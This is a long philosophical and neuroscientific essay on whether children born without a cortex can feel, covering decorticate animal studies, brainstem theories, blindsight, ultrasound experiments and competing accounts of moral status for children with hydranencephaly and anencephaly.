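Jaak Panksepp once asked sixteen graduate students to watch pairs of rats for thirty minutes and say which rat in each pair had no cortex. One had lost its cortex at three days old, and the other had had a sham operation that removed nothing. According to *Affect before diagnosis*, twelve of the sixteen chose the wrong rat, because the one without a cortex seemed more engaged and exploratory. If they had been guessing, about half should have been right, so the rats probably did behave differently, but not in the way the students expected. Perhaps the cortex normally restrains behaviour that lower brain structures produce.

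Coppola reviews decades of similar work. Rats without a cortex mate, rear their young, groom themselves and play almost like other rats. They learn simple associations but fail at harder ones, and they are poor at skilled movements and at hoarding food. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* adds that they often do ordinary things at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

*The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* (Sattin, Leonardi and Picozzi, 2019) describes two of the more careful experiments. Oakley removed 98.8% of the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of a mammal's cortex, from a group of rats and trained them to choose between two doors to reach food. They needed about as many trials as normal rats to learn this, and they ran faster. They also learned to tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones, and had more trouble than normal rats only when Oakley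 switched which pattern led to food.

Bjursten, Norrsell and Norrsell removed the cortex from seven kittens within 13 days of birth. At a month old, the kittens drank from their mother's bowl and played in sudden bursts of running and leaping, as normal kittens do. Over the next month they began to react aggressively to normal kittens during play, and later they increasingly withdrew from the others. One cat learned to choose a black cup over a white one 80 to 100% of the time. When both cups were black and only one held food, it found the food only half the time, so it had not been relying on smell.

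A young brain might reorganise itself after losing its cortex, but this can't fully explain the abilities that remain. Coppola finds that animals operated on as adults have surprisingly similar deficits to those operated on as newborns, although the newborn group does better at some things, such as caring for their young. The adults still show fear, anger and curiosity, and some seek human company. Expressions of joy mostly disappear, which makes it harder to use these animals to interpret a child's laughter.

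Monkeys are the closest comparison to humans, but the evidence from them is poor. Karplus and Kreidl reported in 1914 on seven monkeys that survived more than a day after both hemispheres were removed, one at a time. Only one recovered substantially. Another monkey moved around its whole cage and called like a healthy monkey, but its face showed almost no expression. The surgeons had also removed part of its basal ganglia, and this may explain the blank face, since Gamper's girl could smile without a cortex. Travis and Woolsey later removed the neocortex from two adult monkeys, one of which was blind but could right itself and walk.

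### How much the surgeons removed

Some of these animals may have kept more cortex than the word "decorticate" suggests. Walter Freeman (2007), a neurobiologist at Berkeley, pointed out in a reply to Merker that the word can mean removing only the neocortex, or also removing the older, three-layered cortex, which includes the hippocampus. If researchers temporarily silence only the neocortex, an animal keeps a minimum of purposeful behaviour. If they remove the whole forebrain except an island of hypothalamus, it can make only simple movements towards or away from things. Merker had cited decorticate animals as evidence for his theory, and Freeman asked how much of the older cortex they had kept. Oakley's figure of 98.8% refers only to the neocortex, so it doesn't answer this question.

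In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, Brian Key and his colleagues criticise Merker for relying on a group of "decorticate" rats that he later described as midbrain animals, meaning that they had lost the other structures above the midbrain as well as the cortex. If anything, this correction makes the rats' behaviour more impressive, since they produced it with less brain. But it also makes it harder to know which structures the other "decorticate" animals in the literature had lost.

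Key and colleagues make a stronger objection about sight. Removing the superior colliculus, the main visual structure of the midbrain, has only modest effects on vision in rodents and primates, while damage to the primary visual cortex blinds people. This counts against the idea that sights become conscious in the midbrain in an ordinary brain, but leaves open whether the upper brainstem can support simpler experiences, such as comfort or distress.

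Even a perfectly documented operation would not show what the animal feels. In the mid-nineteenth century, Pflüger pulled the paw of a headless frog and saw it hide the paw under its belly and crouch. He concluded that the frog could feel without its brain. Goltz, who removed the forebrains of frogs, thought by contrast that an animal that fails to respond probably lacks the corresponding feeling, but that a response does not prove the animal has it.

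Hardly anyone now thinks that a headless frog feels pain, so, as with the box jellyfish, the question is how a cat without a cortex differs. One plausible answer is that the cat learns, plays and chooses between cups, whereas the frog makes only a few fixed movements. But this is a difference of degree, and nobody knows how much flexibility is enough for consciousness. If the hypothalamus is intact, cats without a cortex respond to mild provocation with what looks like rage, which physiologists have called "sham rage" since the 1920s. The name implies that the cat feels nothing, but the evidence for that is no better than the evidence that it feels something.

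### Adults who lose part of the brain

In their 750 operations on awake patients, Penfield and Jasper both stimulated the cortex and removed pieces of it. According to Coppola, they found it striking that even extensive removals "interfered little with consciousness". They concluded that the fibres linking the cortex to the structures below it matter more for consciousness than those linking one part of the cortex to another.

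Later cases involve larger losses. Adults can stay conscious after surgeons remove a whole hemisphere. One eight-year-old, born with almost no frontal lobes, had fairly normal emotions, language and memory, although attention and abstract thought were impaired. Coppola cites a patient who had lost the insula completely on both sides but showed every sign of having experiences, including a sense of self. The insula, a fold of cortex that receives signals from inside the body, was once a promising candidate for the source of bodily feeling.

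These cases count against theories that require one particular region, but they are weak evidence that the cortex as a whole is unnecessary, just as a plane that can fly on either of its two engines can't necessarily fly on none. There are no reports of experience from patients whose entire cortex was surgically removed. The famous reports of people with hydrocephalus who live normal lives with apparently very little brain are even weaker evidence, because the excess fluid enlarges the spaces inside the brain but, as Key and colleagues note, doesn't necessarily destroy much cortex.

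By contrast, very small injuries to the brainstem can cause a coma. Parvizi and Damasio studied patients with no detectable damage outside the brainstem, and found that loss of consciousness was associated with damage to both sides of the pons, or to both sides of the upper pons and midbrain. The periaqueductal grey, a column of cells around the fluid channel in the midbrain, also seems important, because cats and monkeys with large lesions there become inert and respond to very little. But an unresponsive animal may still feel something. People with locked-in syndrome, usually caused by damage to the pons, are almost completely paralysed but fully aware, and doctors sometimes mistake them for unconscious.

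Both sides accept that brainstem damage can end consciousness, but they disagree about why. Berlucchi and Marzi (2019), in *Neuropsychology of Consciousness*, recall that most of Penfield's contemporaries thought the brainstem had a menial role, like that of the janitors who heat a university's classrooms. On this view, coma after a brainstem injury shows that the rest of the brain needs the brainstem in order to work, not that the brainstem itself produces consciousness. Berlucchi and Marzi think this view understates the brainstem's role, because several arousal systems work in parallel and may each shape consciousness differently. But even if they are right, the brainstem could be necessary for consciousness without being sufficient.

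Evidence from electrical stimulation has a similar problem. Coppola reports that the strongest effects on feeling come from stimulating areas below the cortex. In one patient, stimulating the substantia nigra, a midbrain structure, brought on severe depression. In a review of 1,537 stimulations of the cortex in 67 patients, stimulating sensory areas changed what patients experienced fairly easily, but stimulating the prefrontal and inner rear areas that many theories emphasise rarely did. But a cortical theorist can say that the midbrain current caused depression only by changing activity in the cortex.

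Experiments on rats answer part of this objection. According to *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, stimulating the brain below the cortex still rewards rats that have no neocortex. So the neocortex isn't needed for the stimulation to work as a reward, though a reward may be able to shape behaviour without the animal feeling pleasure.

### The vegetative state after cortical loss

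If a brainstem is enough for experience, adults who lose the cortex but keep a working brainstem should still feel something. Many patients in a vegetative state seem to be in roughly this position, but they show no sign of feeling anything. When Jennett and Plum named the condition in 1972, they wrote that, judging from behaviour, the cortex was not working in any of these patients, wherever the injury was. The neurosurgeon French had earlier described prolonged loss of consciousness in patients whose entire cortex had been destroyed by inflammation of the brain.

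These patients are the best human evidence for the cortical view, but their injuries are rarely confined to the cortex. Coppola points out that massive cortical loss usually comes from poisoning or from a failure of oxygen or metabolism, which can also harm the thalamus and brainstem. A patient without awareness may therefore have damage beyond the cortex. He cites a clinical textbook that calls the lack of evidence from purely cortical destruction "surprising". Some patients who seemed unaware also turned out to be aware when researchers asked them to do something and saw their brain activity change.

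The psychologist Ward (2007) objected to Merker that evidence from healthy as well as brain-damaged people ties consciousness to the thalamus and cortex working together. He also thought Merker's behavioural signs of consciousness were vague enough to lead to contradictory conclusions about who is conscious.

### Blindsight, and whether feelings have an equivalent

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but can guess correctly where a light is or which way it is moving. Neuropsychologists call this blindsight.

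A sceptic might suspect that these people see faintly and are just reluctant to say so. Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues (2025), in *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception*, describe two findings that make this less likely. One comes from comparing two ways of asking about a faint target:

- In a yes/no task, a target may or may not appear, and the person says whether it did.
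- In a two-interval task, the target always appears in one of two periods, and the person has to say which.

Researchers measure performance by a number called d′, which is zero for pure guessing and rises as the person gets better at telling the target from its absence. The two-interval task gives the person two periods to compare, so standard theory predicts a score about 1.4 times as high:

d′ (two-interval) = √2 × d′ (yes/no)

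In blindsight, yes/no performance is much worse than this formula predicts. A patient known as G.Y. was right 75% of the time on one visual task. But when researchers let him bet on his answers, he did not bet more on the correct ones, so he seemed to have no idea when he was right.

Blindsight supports the cortical view because it shows that a person can use visual information without any experience they can report. Berlucchi and Marzi add that some patients unknowingly detect how shapes are arranged even when the image goes to a hemisphere that has no cortex. A child with hydranencephaly who follows a face may be doing something similar. But G.Y. and patients like him usually show their ability when a researcher makes them guess, whereas these children turn, smile and fuss without being asked. Most people with blindsight also have a large amount of working cortex, so blindsight does not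 show what a brainstem does by itself.

Mark Solms thinks that blindsight is the wrong model for these children, because feelings have no equivalent of blindsight. He told Scientific American that there would have been "no mystery to begin with" if researchers had started with feeling instead of vision. In *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* (2012), Solms and Panksepp endorse Freud's view that emotions are conscious by definition. They accept that a creature may feel sad without recognising that it is sad, but not that it could be sad without feeling it.

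This may be right about the word "sadness", but it doesn't tell us whether a crying child is sad. Key and colleagues also reject the idea of unfelt pain. They call the nervous system's response to harm nociception when it occurs without feeling, and would ask whether the child has pain or only nociception. Emotional behaviour can occur without the matching feeling. Adults under ether can still make reflexive responses, and some people with brain damage laugh or cry uncontrollably but say they are neither amused nor sad.

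Solms's argument is stronger if he restricts the claim to more complex behaviour. Nobody seems to have described a person who seeks out comfort, prefers one companion to another and becomes distressed when left alone, but sincerely reports feeling nothing. Caregivers describe most of this behaviour in children with hydranencephaly. But anyone able to report feeling nothing has a large amount of cortex, so we can learn little from the lack of such cases about what happens without a cortex.

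### Never having a cortex, and losing one

Aleman and Merker suggest that a brainstem may function better alone if it matures without a cortex. This would explain why a child with hydranencephaly might feel something when an adult who lost the cortex does not. Coppola makes a similar comparison for the cerebellum. Some people born without one live fairly normal lives, but damage to it in adulthood can cause hallucinations and uncontrollable outbursts of emotion.

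The neuroscientist James Sprague discovered an effect in cats that shows how losing cortex can disable a healthy midbrain. Damage to the visual cortex can leave an animal unable to respond to what is in front of it, and further damage to the superior colliculi can restore some of that ability. The usual explanation is that losing the cortex leaves the midbrain under too much inhibition, which the second injury relieves.

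An adult in a vegetative state is therefore a poor guide to what a child with hydranencephaly can feel. Operations on adult rats and cats suggest that the age at which an animal loses its cortex matters less than one might expect, but an adult human may depend on the cortex far more than a rat does.

### How far the behaviour should change anyone's mind

In his review *Major theories of consciousness may have been focusing on the wrong part* (2025), Coppola brings these kinds of evidence together. He argues that changes to the cortex or cerebellum alter experience, while damage to older structures can abolish it, and that animals and children with little or no cortex still behave as if they feel. He concludes that the structures below the cortex are probably sufficient for basic experience and that the cortex expands and refines it. He presents this as tentative, noting that stimulating one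 region may work by affecting another, and that older parts of a child's brain may take on some of the cortex's roles.

His conclusion depends on treating behaviour as a sign of experience, as doctors do at the bedside. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the same behaviour would be without experience. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose someone starts out 20% confident that a brainstem is enough for basic experience. They then learn that a child with no working cortex smiles at familiar voices and cries when left alone. If a brainstem is enough, they think, this behaviour is 90% likely. Their new confidence depends on *q*, the chance of seeing the behaviour if a brainstem is not enough and the child feels nothing:

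new confidence = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × *q*)

| Chance of the behaviour without experience (*q*) | New confidence that a brainstem is enough |
|---|---|
| 90% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 10% | 69% |

Two people who start with the same confidence and accept the same videos of a child could end up at 27% and 69% because they choose different values of *q*. A cortical theorist will choose a high value, pointing to headless frogs, reflexes under ether and blindsight. A brainstem theorist will choose a low one, because the children learn, have preferences and respond differently to different people. Much of the dispute is about *q*, and more videos of smiling children won't settle it.

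The behaviour of rats without a cortex and the behaviour of children without one should also not be counted as independent evidence. If unconscious circuits can produce play and distress in a rat, it is more likely that they can do so in a child. Starting from 20%, two independent observations with *q* at 10% would raise confidence to about 95%, but the rats and children together should raise it less.

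### Focused ultrasound

Researchers could estimate *q* better by studying emotional reactions in adults who can say whether they feel anything. Focused ultrasound could help, because it sends pressure waves through the skull that meet at one point and change the activity of neurons there. At 500,000 cycles a second the waves are about 3 millimetres long, which roughly limits how small the target can be, though the affected area can be several times longer.

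Daniel Freeman, a neurophysiologist at MIT, and colleagues set out a plan for using ultrasound to study consciousness. Freeman and Matthias Michel disagree about whether consciousness arises in the cortex, so they have a reason to design tests that both would accept. Their example is pain, which might arise in the anterior cingulate cortex, in the periaqueductal grey, or only when both are active. Because the two areas are connected in both directions, stimulating either one also affects the other. Researchers might separate their roles by using ultrasound to excite one while suppressing the other, or by comparing how soon pain begins after stimulating each.

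They suggest a similar test for fear. Patients sometimes report fear when surgeons stimulate the amygdala, but the feeling may arise in areas that receive its signals. If researchers suppressed those areas while volunteers did a task that engages the amygdala, they could learn whether the amygdala's activity is enough for fear. LeDoux predicts that it is not.

Michel would be "blown away" if ultrasound aimed deep in the brain restored pain that a person had lost through cortical damage. Cortical theorists would find this result hard to dismiss. They usually reply that deep stimulation works by exciting the cortex above it, but that reply is weaker when the relevant cortex is missing. Most of the person's cortex would still be there, though, and another part of it might have taken over the role of the damaged part. If the pain did not return, the experiment would show very little, since the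 ultrasound might have failed to excite its target. When researchers aimed ultrasound at the visual cortex, people saw light in an earlier study but saw nothing in a later one.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *New tool could tell us how consciousness works* (2026) reports that Freeman and Michel are planning experiments. Nautilus' *The search for where consciousness lives in the brain* says some of these will target the visual and frontal cortex, not the brainstem. Other groups have begun work on deeper structures. In *Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers* (2026), Hopkins, Cain and colleagues found that ultrasound aimed at the central thalamus slowed the responses of 27 volunteers and caused more lapses of attention. This shows that ultrasound can influence wakefulness, which every theory already attributes partly to structures below the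 cortex. Like the participants in the 2025 adversarial test, all the volunteers had a whole cortex.

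## Moral theories that rest moral status on the mind

Many philosophers think that an individual's moral status comes from that individual's own mind, but they disagree about how much of a mind is enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes a "commonsense view" that gives full moral status to infants and to people with severe cognitive impairments, as long as they can be conscious. People agree much less about humans who can't be conscious, a group in which the article includes infants with anencephaly. Evidence that a child with hydranencephaly feels something would therefore move the child from a disputed group into one that most people agree about. But nobody has fully explained why the commonsense view is right without also giving most animals full moral status.

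### Any being that can feel

In the chapter *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum explain why they think moral status requires sentience. In their view, a being matters for its own sake only if it has interests, and it has interests only if things can go better or worse from its own point of view. That requires pleasant or unpleasant experiences. They point out that a car needs fuel, but running out of fuel isn't bad for the car. They also think that every being with interests has some moral status, because they see no good reason to ignore anyone's interests.

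If an infant with anencephaly has no experiences, nothing can go well or badly for the infant, so the infant has no claims. DeGrazia and Millum accept the common assumption that these infants are unconscious, and use them as a counterexample to the idea that all living humans have moral status. On their view, a child with hydranencephaly who felt nothing would be in the same position, but an adult in an irreversible coma may not be. They think a grandfather who strongly wanted to avoid life support still has an interest in others honouring that wish. A child who has never had an experience has never had a wish, and so lacks the claim that the adult can have.

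If the infant has even simple feelings, the conclusion changes. Comparable interests count equally on this view, so moderate pain in an infant with anencephaly matters as much as moderate pain in an adult. The philosopher Peter Singer, who applies the same principle to animals, says that "pain is pain". But the feelings must be good or bad in some way. In *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, DeGrazia asks whether a creature would have interests if nothing it experienced were pleasant or unpleasant. A child who experienced only a faint, neutral glow would raise that question, but most observations of children with hydranencephaly concern comfort and distress.

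Equal pain matters equally no matter who feels it, but how much death harms someone depends on what they lose. An infant with anencephaly would usually lose hours or days of simple experience. A child with hydranencephaly might lose decades, and most caregivers in Aleman and Merker's survey described their child as happy.

DeGrazia and Millum hold that not every sentient being has rights. They give full rights only to persons, meaning beings who understand their lives as a kind of story, and weaker rights to beings with some awareness of themselves over time, such as a dog that hides a bone to eat later. A child with hydranencephaly who expects a favourite video at the usual time may have a trace of this awareness. Without it, the child would have no right that stops others from sacrificing the child's interests for someone else's greater benefit. DeGrazia and Millum allow harmful research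 on mice if the expected benefits exceed all the costs and no alternative offers a better balance. In principle, the same test would apply to a child without this awareness.

They do protect ordinary infants, because an infant will probably become a person and injuring the infant could harm that later person. This reason doesn't cover a child who will never become a person. They would still give every living human legal rights from birth, partly because a clear line works better in law and partly because most people would find the alternative very distressing. They concede that the second reason wouldn't apply in a society without those feelings, and call this implication "a theoretical pill we have to swallow".

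In a footnote about Merker's evidence, they say that children with hydranencephaly, unlike infants with anencephaly, keep some of their cortex. Many of these children do, but apparently not all. Whether a child has any cortex left shouldn't matter on their own theory, because a child who can feel has moral status whichever part of the brain produces the feeling.

### A sense of oneself over time

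Michael Tooley argued in the 1970s that a right to life requires much more than the ability to feel. He thought that to have this right, a being must be able to want to go on living, and so must think of itself as a subject of experiences that continues over time. The bioethicist H. Tristram Engelhardt similarly reserved personhood in the strict sense for self-conscious, rational beings, though he thought society could choose to treat infants as persons.

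On Tooley's view, neither an infant with anencephaly nor a child with hydranencephaly has a right to life, even if they feel something, though causing them pain could still be wrong. Sleeping adults do have a right to life on this view. *The Positive and Negative Rights of Pre-Natal Organisms and Infants/Children* (Andersson, 2007) explains that Tooley pointed to their desire to go on living before they lost consciousness.

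But a healthy newborn doesn't have a sense of self over time either, and most people take this as a reason to reject the theory. Its defenders can say that killing a newborn is wrong for other reasons, such as the harm to the parents. But these are not reasons for the newborn's own sake, and they vary with the child's circumstances. A child with hydranencephaly would have strong indirect protection if her family adored her, but much less if she lived in an institution without visitors.

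### McMahan on ties to one's own future

Jeff McMahan's account depends more on what the child's mind is like. He thinks that how bad death is for someone depends on how much good it takes away and on how closely their mind is connected, through memories, desires and intentions, to the future self who would have had that good. He calls the resulting stake in staying alive a time-relative interest.

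McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, imagines an "unconnected individual", a being that feels pleasure and pain but has no memories, desires, hopes or fears. He thinks nothing would be lost if such a being ceased to exist and an exact copy took over its pleasant experiences. There is still a reason to stop its suffering for its own sake, so he says it has "moral standing". He reserves "moral status" for individuals who matter in themselves, and doesn't think an unconnected individual does. On the broader definition most philosophers use, it would have a very limited kind of moral status.

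If an infant with anencephaly could feel anything, the infant might well be unconnected in this sense. The infant's pain would matter, but apart from the effects on other people, the only reason against a painless death would be the value of any pleasant experiences the infant had left.

It is harder to say how McMahan's account applies to a child with hydranencephaly who has feelings. Caregivers' reports of recognition and preferences suggest memory and desire. But a child might have feelings and learn only unconsciously, and it is not clear that unconscious learning would connect one moment of the child's life to the next in the way McMahan has in mind. He also considers extending the category to beings with only very weak connections over short periods, which might include some of these children. If the connections are strong enough, the child has some moral status on his account, comparable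 to that of an animal with a similar mind.

The table assumes that the child can feel and has a mostly pleasant life.

| View | Reason, for the child's own sake, not to end the life of an infant with anencephaly | The same for a child with hydranencephaly |
|---|---|---|
| DeGrazia and Millum | The loss of hours or days of simple experience | The loss of years of enjoyment, and weak rights if the child has some awareness of time |
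| Tooley | No right to life | No right to life |
| McMahan | The value of the few pleasant experiences left | The value of years of pleasant experiences, and some further protection if memory and desire connect them |

McMahan also differs from Singer in suggesting that a person's moral status might multiply the weight of her suffering. Suppose an unconnected individual's suffering has a badness of 100 and a person's has a badness of 90. If the multiplier for persons is 2, the person's suffering counts as 180, so a doctor who could help only one of them should help the person. Singer would have the doctor help the unconnected individual, whose suffering is worse.

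McMahan isn't confident about this. He recalls the agony of his kidney stones and imagines a stranger who flips a coin to decide whether to relieve him or an animal in equal pain. He doubts he could sincerely complain that the stranger should have chosen him because of his higher moral status. He ends up thinking that an animal's suffering matters somewhat less than a person's, but not much less. Singer and McMahan therefore agree that a child who can suffer has a claim to relief, and they disagree only when someone else needs the same help.

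### Potential

Many philosophers try to protect newborns by adding that a being can have full moral status because it will develop a sophisticated mind. Joel Feinberg objected that a potential US president has no right to command the military. One reply is that potential often affects how people should treat someone. Adults educate children partly so that the children can vote later, and would wrong them by not doing so.

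It is much harder to say that an infant with anencephaly has the relevant potential. Tooley distinguished three kinds:

- Active potential: everything needed to produce the trait is already in the being, and nothing in it gets in the way.
- Latent potential: everything needed is there, but something in the being blocks it.
- Passive potential: other things could act on the being so that it acquired the trait.

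An infant with anencephaly has neither active nor latent potential to become a person, because it doesn't have a finished brain that something is blocking. It has passive potential only in the sense that future technology might build the missing parts. But Tooley pointed out that in this sense a random collection of matter could be a potential person too.

Tooley thought that ordinary fetuses also have only passive potential, because they need nourishment from outside. Andersson replied in 2007 that a being has the relevant potential if its genes would lead it along a normal path to autonomous agency, given nourishment and no interference. Her view protects ordinary fetuses and newborns, but an infant with anencephaly will not develop a cortex even with nourishment.

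The embryo may once have had this potential. Andersson discusses phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that causes intellectual disability unless the child follows a special diet. She leans towards counting the child as a potential agent, at least if diet alone is enough to prevent the disability. By similar reasoning, an embryo whose neural tube would have closed if its mother had had more folate was probably a potential agent until the tube failed to close. A fetus with hydranencephaly was probably one until its cerebral hemispheres lost their blood supply. But it is difficult to see why lost potential should give a child rights, when it is hard to justify rights on these theories even for people who once had sophisticated minds and lost them.

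Some philosophers require both consciousness and potential. Against Professional Philosophy's *A Theory of Human Dignity* (2021) counts a being that isn't yet a full person as a person if it can be conscious and would become a full person in the natural course of its development. According to the essay, infants with anencephaly aren't persons because they lack any capacity for consciousness. A child with hydranencephaly who felt something would be conscious but wouldn't develop into a full person, so the child still wouldn't count as a person on this view.

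*Revisiting the argument from fetal potential* draws the harsher conclusion that an infant who could never develop beyond the mental age of a few months would lose very little by dying, and would have an almost negligible interest in living. This seems wrong for a child who could enjoy twenty more years of music and company. McMahan has a better reason for thinking that her interest is weak, which is that her mind has few connections to those years, even if they would contain a great deal of pleasure.

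### Andersson's argument about hydranencephaly

The philosopher Anna-Karin Andersson later argued, in *Congenitally decorticate children's potential and rights* (2020), that children with hydranencephaly do have potential, and rights because of it. The paper builds on the work of Alan Gewirth, who argued that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and a basic level of well-being, must claim rights to them, and can't consistently deny the same rights to other agents. He also thought that beings who only partly qualify as agents have rights in proportion to how close they come to being full agents.

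Andersson examines Gewirth's criteria critically and then applies a rights-based framework to these children. In outline, her case is:

1. Agents have rights to what they need in order to act.
2. Potential agents, and beings with a rudimentary capacity for agency, have some rights too.
3. Studies of children born without most of their cortex support the claim that they have both the potential and the rudimentary capacity.
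4. So these children have rights, including "preparatory rights" to a stimulating intellectual and social environment.

Her earlier work makes the claim about potential harder to accept. In 2007 she held that potential doesn't come in degrees and requires a path of normal development, and that a being who is neither an actual nor a potential agent has no rights. A child with hydranencephaly isn't on a normal path to autonomous agency. The 2020 argument therefore needs a more modest kind of potential, perhaps the potential to learn to work a switch or play a game with a parent.

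This more modest potential matters most for a child who is unresponsive because of neglect, as Shewmon and colleagues think can happen after a vegetative diagnosis. She might have developed some agency with more attention, but she shows none now, so an argument based only on her current abilities would not cover her.

The factual claim is less secure. Andersson (2020), in *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?*, acknowledges the objection that the children's behaviour might be only sophisticated reflexes. The seriousness of this objection depends on what rudimentary agency means. If it means only changing behaviour to get a result, the infant who learned to blink for a reward might qualify, but so might a monkey's trained spinal cord, which nobody thinks has rights. If it means wanting the result, the argument needs evidence that the child has desires, and most of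 that evidence comes from the same disputed observations. A controlled test of whether the child can learn to work a switch would help, though someone who thinks consciousness requires a cortex could still call the learning unconscious.

Her conclusion about care is more secure than her argument for it. Someone who thinks only feeling matters would also want the child to have music and company, because the child probably enjoys them. If the child feels nothing, the family has lost little by trying. Her argument doesn't apply to anencephaly, since those infants have shown much less sign of agency and rarely live long enough to develop any.

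### Children and animals with similar minds

If Gewirth is right that rights grow with agency, a healthy dog should have stronger rights than a child with hydranencephaly. Most people would reject that conclusion, but it is difficult to avoid for anyone who rests moral status on the mind. Philosophers call the general problem the argument from marginal cases, or sometimes the argument from species overlap. For these children it runs:

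1. A child without a cortex who can feel has full moral status.
2. Individuals with similar mental capacities have similar moral status, and greater capacities don't lower it.
3. Many animals have mental capacities similar to or greater than the child's.
4. So those animals have full moral status.

Premise 3 is hard to deny, since even rats that have lost their cortex can learn and play, and a dog can do far more. That leaves three ways to avoid the conclusion.

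Someone could accept the conclusion and treat these animals as having full moral status. This position is consistent, and Singer's readers may find parts of it attractive, but its implications are very hard to accept. Killing a pig for food would be about as wrong as killing a child. DeGrazia and Millum imagine a family with two children whose house is full of rats that probably carry disease. If nonlethal methods have failed, most people think the parents may kill the rats. But if rats had the same rights as people, the parents couldn't justify this by weighing the children's health against the rats' lives.

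Another option is to reject premise 1 and say that the child has less than full moral status. The child would then have the protection that people owe to a pig or a rat with a similar mind. That could be more than pigs and rats get now, because many philosophers think that people treat animals far too badly. But it would still allow, in principle, some harmful experiments on the child that would be wrong to do on an adult. A society could treat the child as having full moral status anyway. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* lists status "by courtesy" or "by proxy" among the possible answers. If the only reason for the courtesy is to spare the parents or keep the law simple, though, the protection isn't for the child's own sake.

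This option also threatens equality among adults, because if moral status rises with mental capacity, more intelligent people should have more of it. Todorović (2021), in *The Moral Status of Animals*, defends degrees of moral status for sentient animals. McMahan is also drawn to degrees but admits that a fully graded account conflicts with widely accepted ideals of equality. Setting a threshold above which everyone has equal status avoids this conflict, but its defenders have to explain why a small difference in capacity near the threshold matters so much when large differences above it don't matter at all.

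The remaining option is to reject premise 2 and say that something other than the child's own mind, such as being human or belonging to a family, gives the child full moral status. This requires explaining why that feature matters morally. Singer compares favouring one's own species to racism, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* quotes. DeGrazia and Millum point out that every human is also a primate, a mammal and a vertebrate, and they think it is arbitrary to single out the species. They also object that if relationships give the child status, a child whom nobody loved would lose it. Anyone who takes this option also has to say whether an infant with anencephaly who feels nothing has the same status as a child who feels, since both are human and both usually have parents who love them.

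## Moral theories that rest moral status on being human or on relationships

Some philosophers think both children have the same full moral status as any adult because of the kind of being they are. Lee and George (2008) defend a detailed version of this view in *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity*, arguing that full moral status comes from a rational nature, meaning a natural capacity for conceptual thought and free choice. Someone can have this capacity without being able to use it yet, or ever.

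On Lee and George's view, being human guarantees full moral status only because every human has a rational nature. An alien with a rational nature would also have full moral status, so Singer's comparison with racism does not obviously apply.

### Whether every human has a rational nature

Applied to anencephaly, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every being with a rational nature has full moral status.
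2. Every living human organism has a rational nature.
3. An infant with anencephaly is a living human organism.
4. So the infant has full moral status.

The same steps apply to a child with hydranencephaly.

Lee and George defend premise 1 partly by appealing to equality. They argue that if moral status rose with mental capacity, some people would matter more than others, and animals could come before children. If a rat had a slightly worse toothache than a child, we would have to help the rat first. By contrast, a being either has a given nature or lacks it. This is a good argument against fully graded theories, but not against theories that set a threshold.

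Lee (2017), in *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject of Rights*, adds a thought experiment in which a brain disease puts him in a coma. He will wake up without any of his memories or skills and will have to learn to walk and talk again. Killing him during the coma would clearly be wrong. His past thoughts and desires can't explain why, because they are gone for good. Lee concludes that killing him would be wrong because his nature directs him towards a rational life.

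The example is a problem for Tooley, who based sleeping adults' right to life on the desires they had before they fell asleep. It is much less useful for judging anencephaly, because the patient in the example will recover. Killing him may be wrong because it takes away the life he would have had, and an infant with anencephaly has no such life ahead.

Premise 2 is therefore the crucial one. John Finnis, a legal philosopher, holds that to be a person is to belong to a kind of being with a rational nature. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, calls this the nature-of-the-kind argument and illustrates it with an infant born with anencephaly. It is human nature to have cerebral hemispheres, so it is the infant's nature to have them, even though it has none. If moral status depends on a being's nature, the infant has the same status as everyone else.

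McMahan objects that what is typical of a species is not automatically part of each member's nature. He imagines that the doctrine of original sin is true, but that God creates one sinless woman, who has never heard of Jesus. If the typical features of humans determined how God should treat her, she would deserve hell, like any other unsaved person. Most people would say that a just God would judge her by whether she herself was sinful.

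One could reply that punishment depends on what an individual deserves, whereas nobody has to earn protection from being killed. This reply may answer the example, but it doesn't explain why a capacity that other humans have should protect someone who lacks it.

Lee agrees with McMahan that rights can't rest on what typical humans can do, and that the individual itself must have whatever property confers them. But he claims that an infant with anencephaly does have the capacity to reason, and that something blocks it. He calls this a radical capacity, meaning one that an organism has because of how it is made, even if using it would take time or healing. An untrained student can truthfully say that she can run a marathon, if she means after eight or ten weeks of training. Lee argues that an embryo with anencephaly had the genetic programme for building a brain, that an internal fault stopped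 the programme, and that surgeons may one day learn to correct the fault.

Lee's view of brain death makes this hard to accept. He thinks that a body on a ventilator is no longer a human being once the whole brain has died, because it has no brain and can't grow one. Some philosophers suggest that such a body keeps its radical capacity because it might regrow a brain with transplanted stem cells, but Lee rejects this. An infant with anencephaly can't grow a cortex either, so it is unclear why imagined surgery should count for the infant when imagined stem cells don't count for the body. Lee answers that we can't rule out recovery while part of the brain survives. That is plausible after an injury, but an infant with anencephaly has no earlier function to recover.

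Lee accepts that a being without any radical capacity to reason would not be a human being. So if he is wrong about the surgery, his theory seems to imply that the infant is not a human being, which is the opposite of what he wants to show.

Evidence of feeling could help him here. Lee and Grisez, in *Total Brain Death*, argue that a human organism ceases to exist when it loses the radical capacity for sentience, meaning the ability to sense or to develop that ability. An infant whose brainstem supported some feeling would pass this test, while one who felt nothing and never could would look much more like the body on the ventilator. So experience matters indirectly even to a theory that gives it no official role, because it would show that the infant is a living human being, though not that the infant has a capacity to reason.

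### The Catholic bishops and Benedict Ashley

The National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Moral Principles Concerning Infants with Anencephaly* (1996) rejects the argument that doctors may deliver these infants early, even where this would be wrong for other infants, because they seem to lack cognitive function and will soon die. The bishops hold that human dignity does not depend on the condition of the body, and that doubts about these infants' dignity "have no solid ground". If any doubt remains, they say, the child should have the benefit of it.

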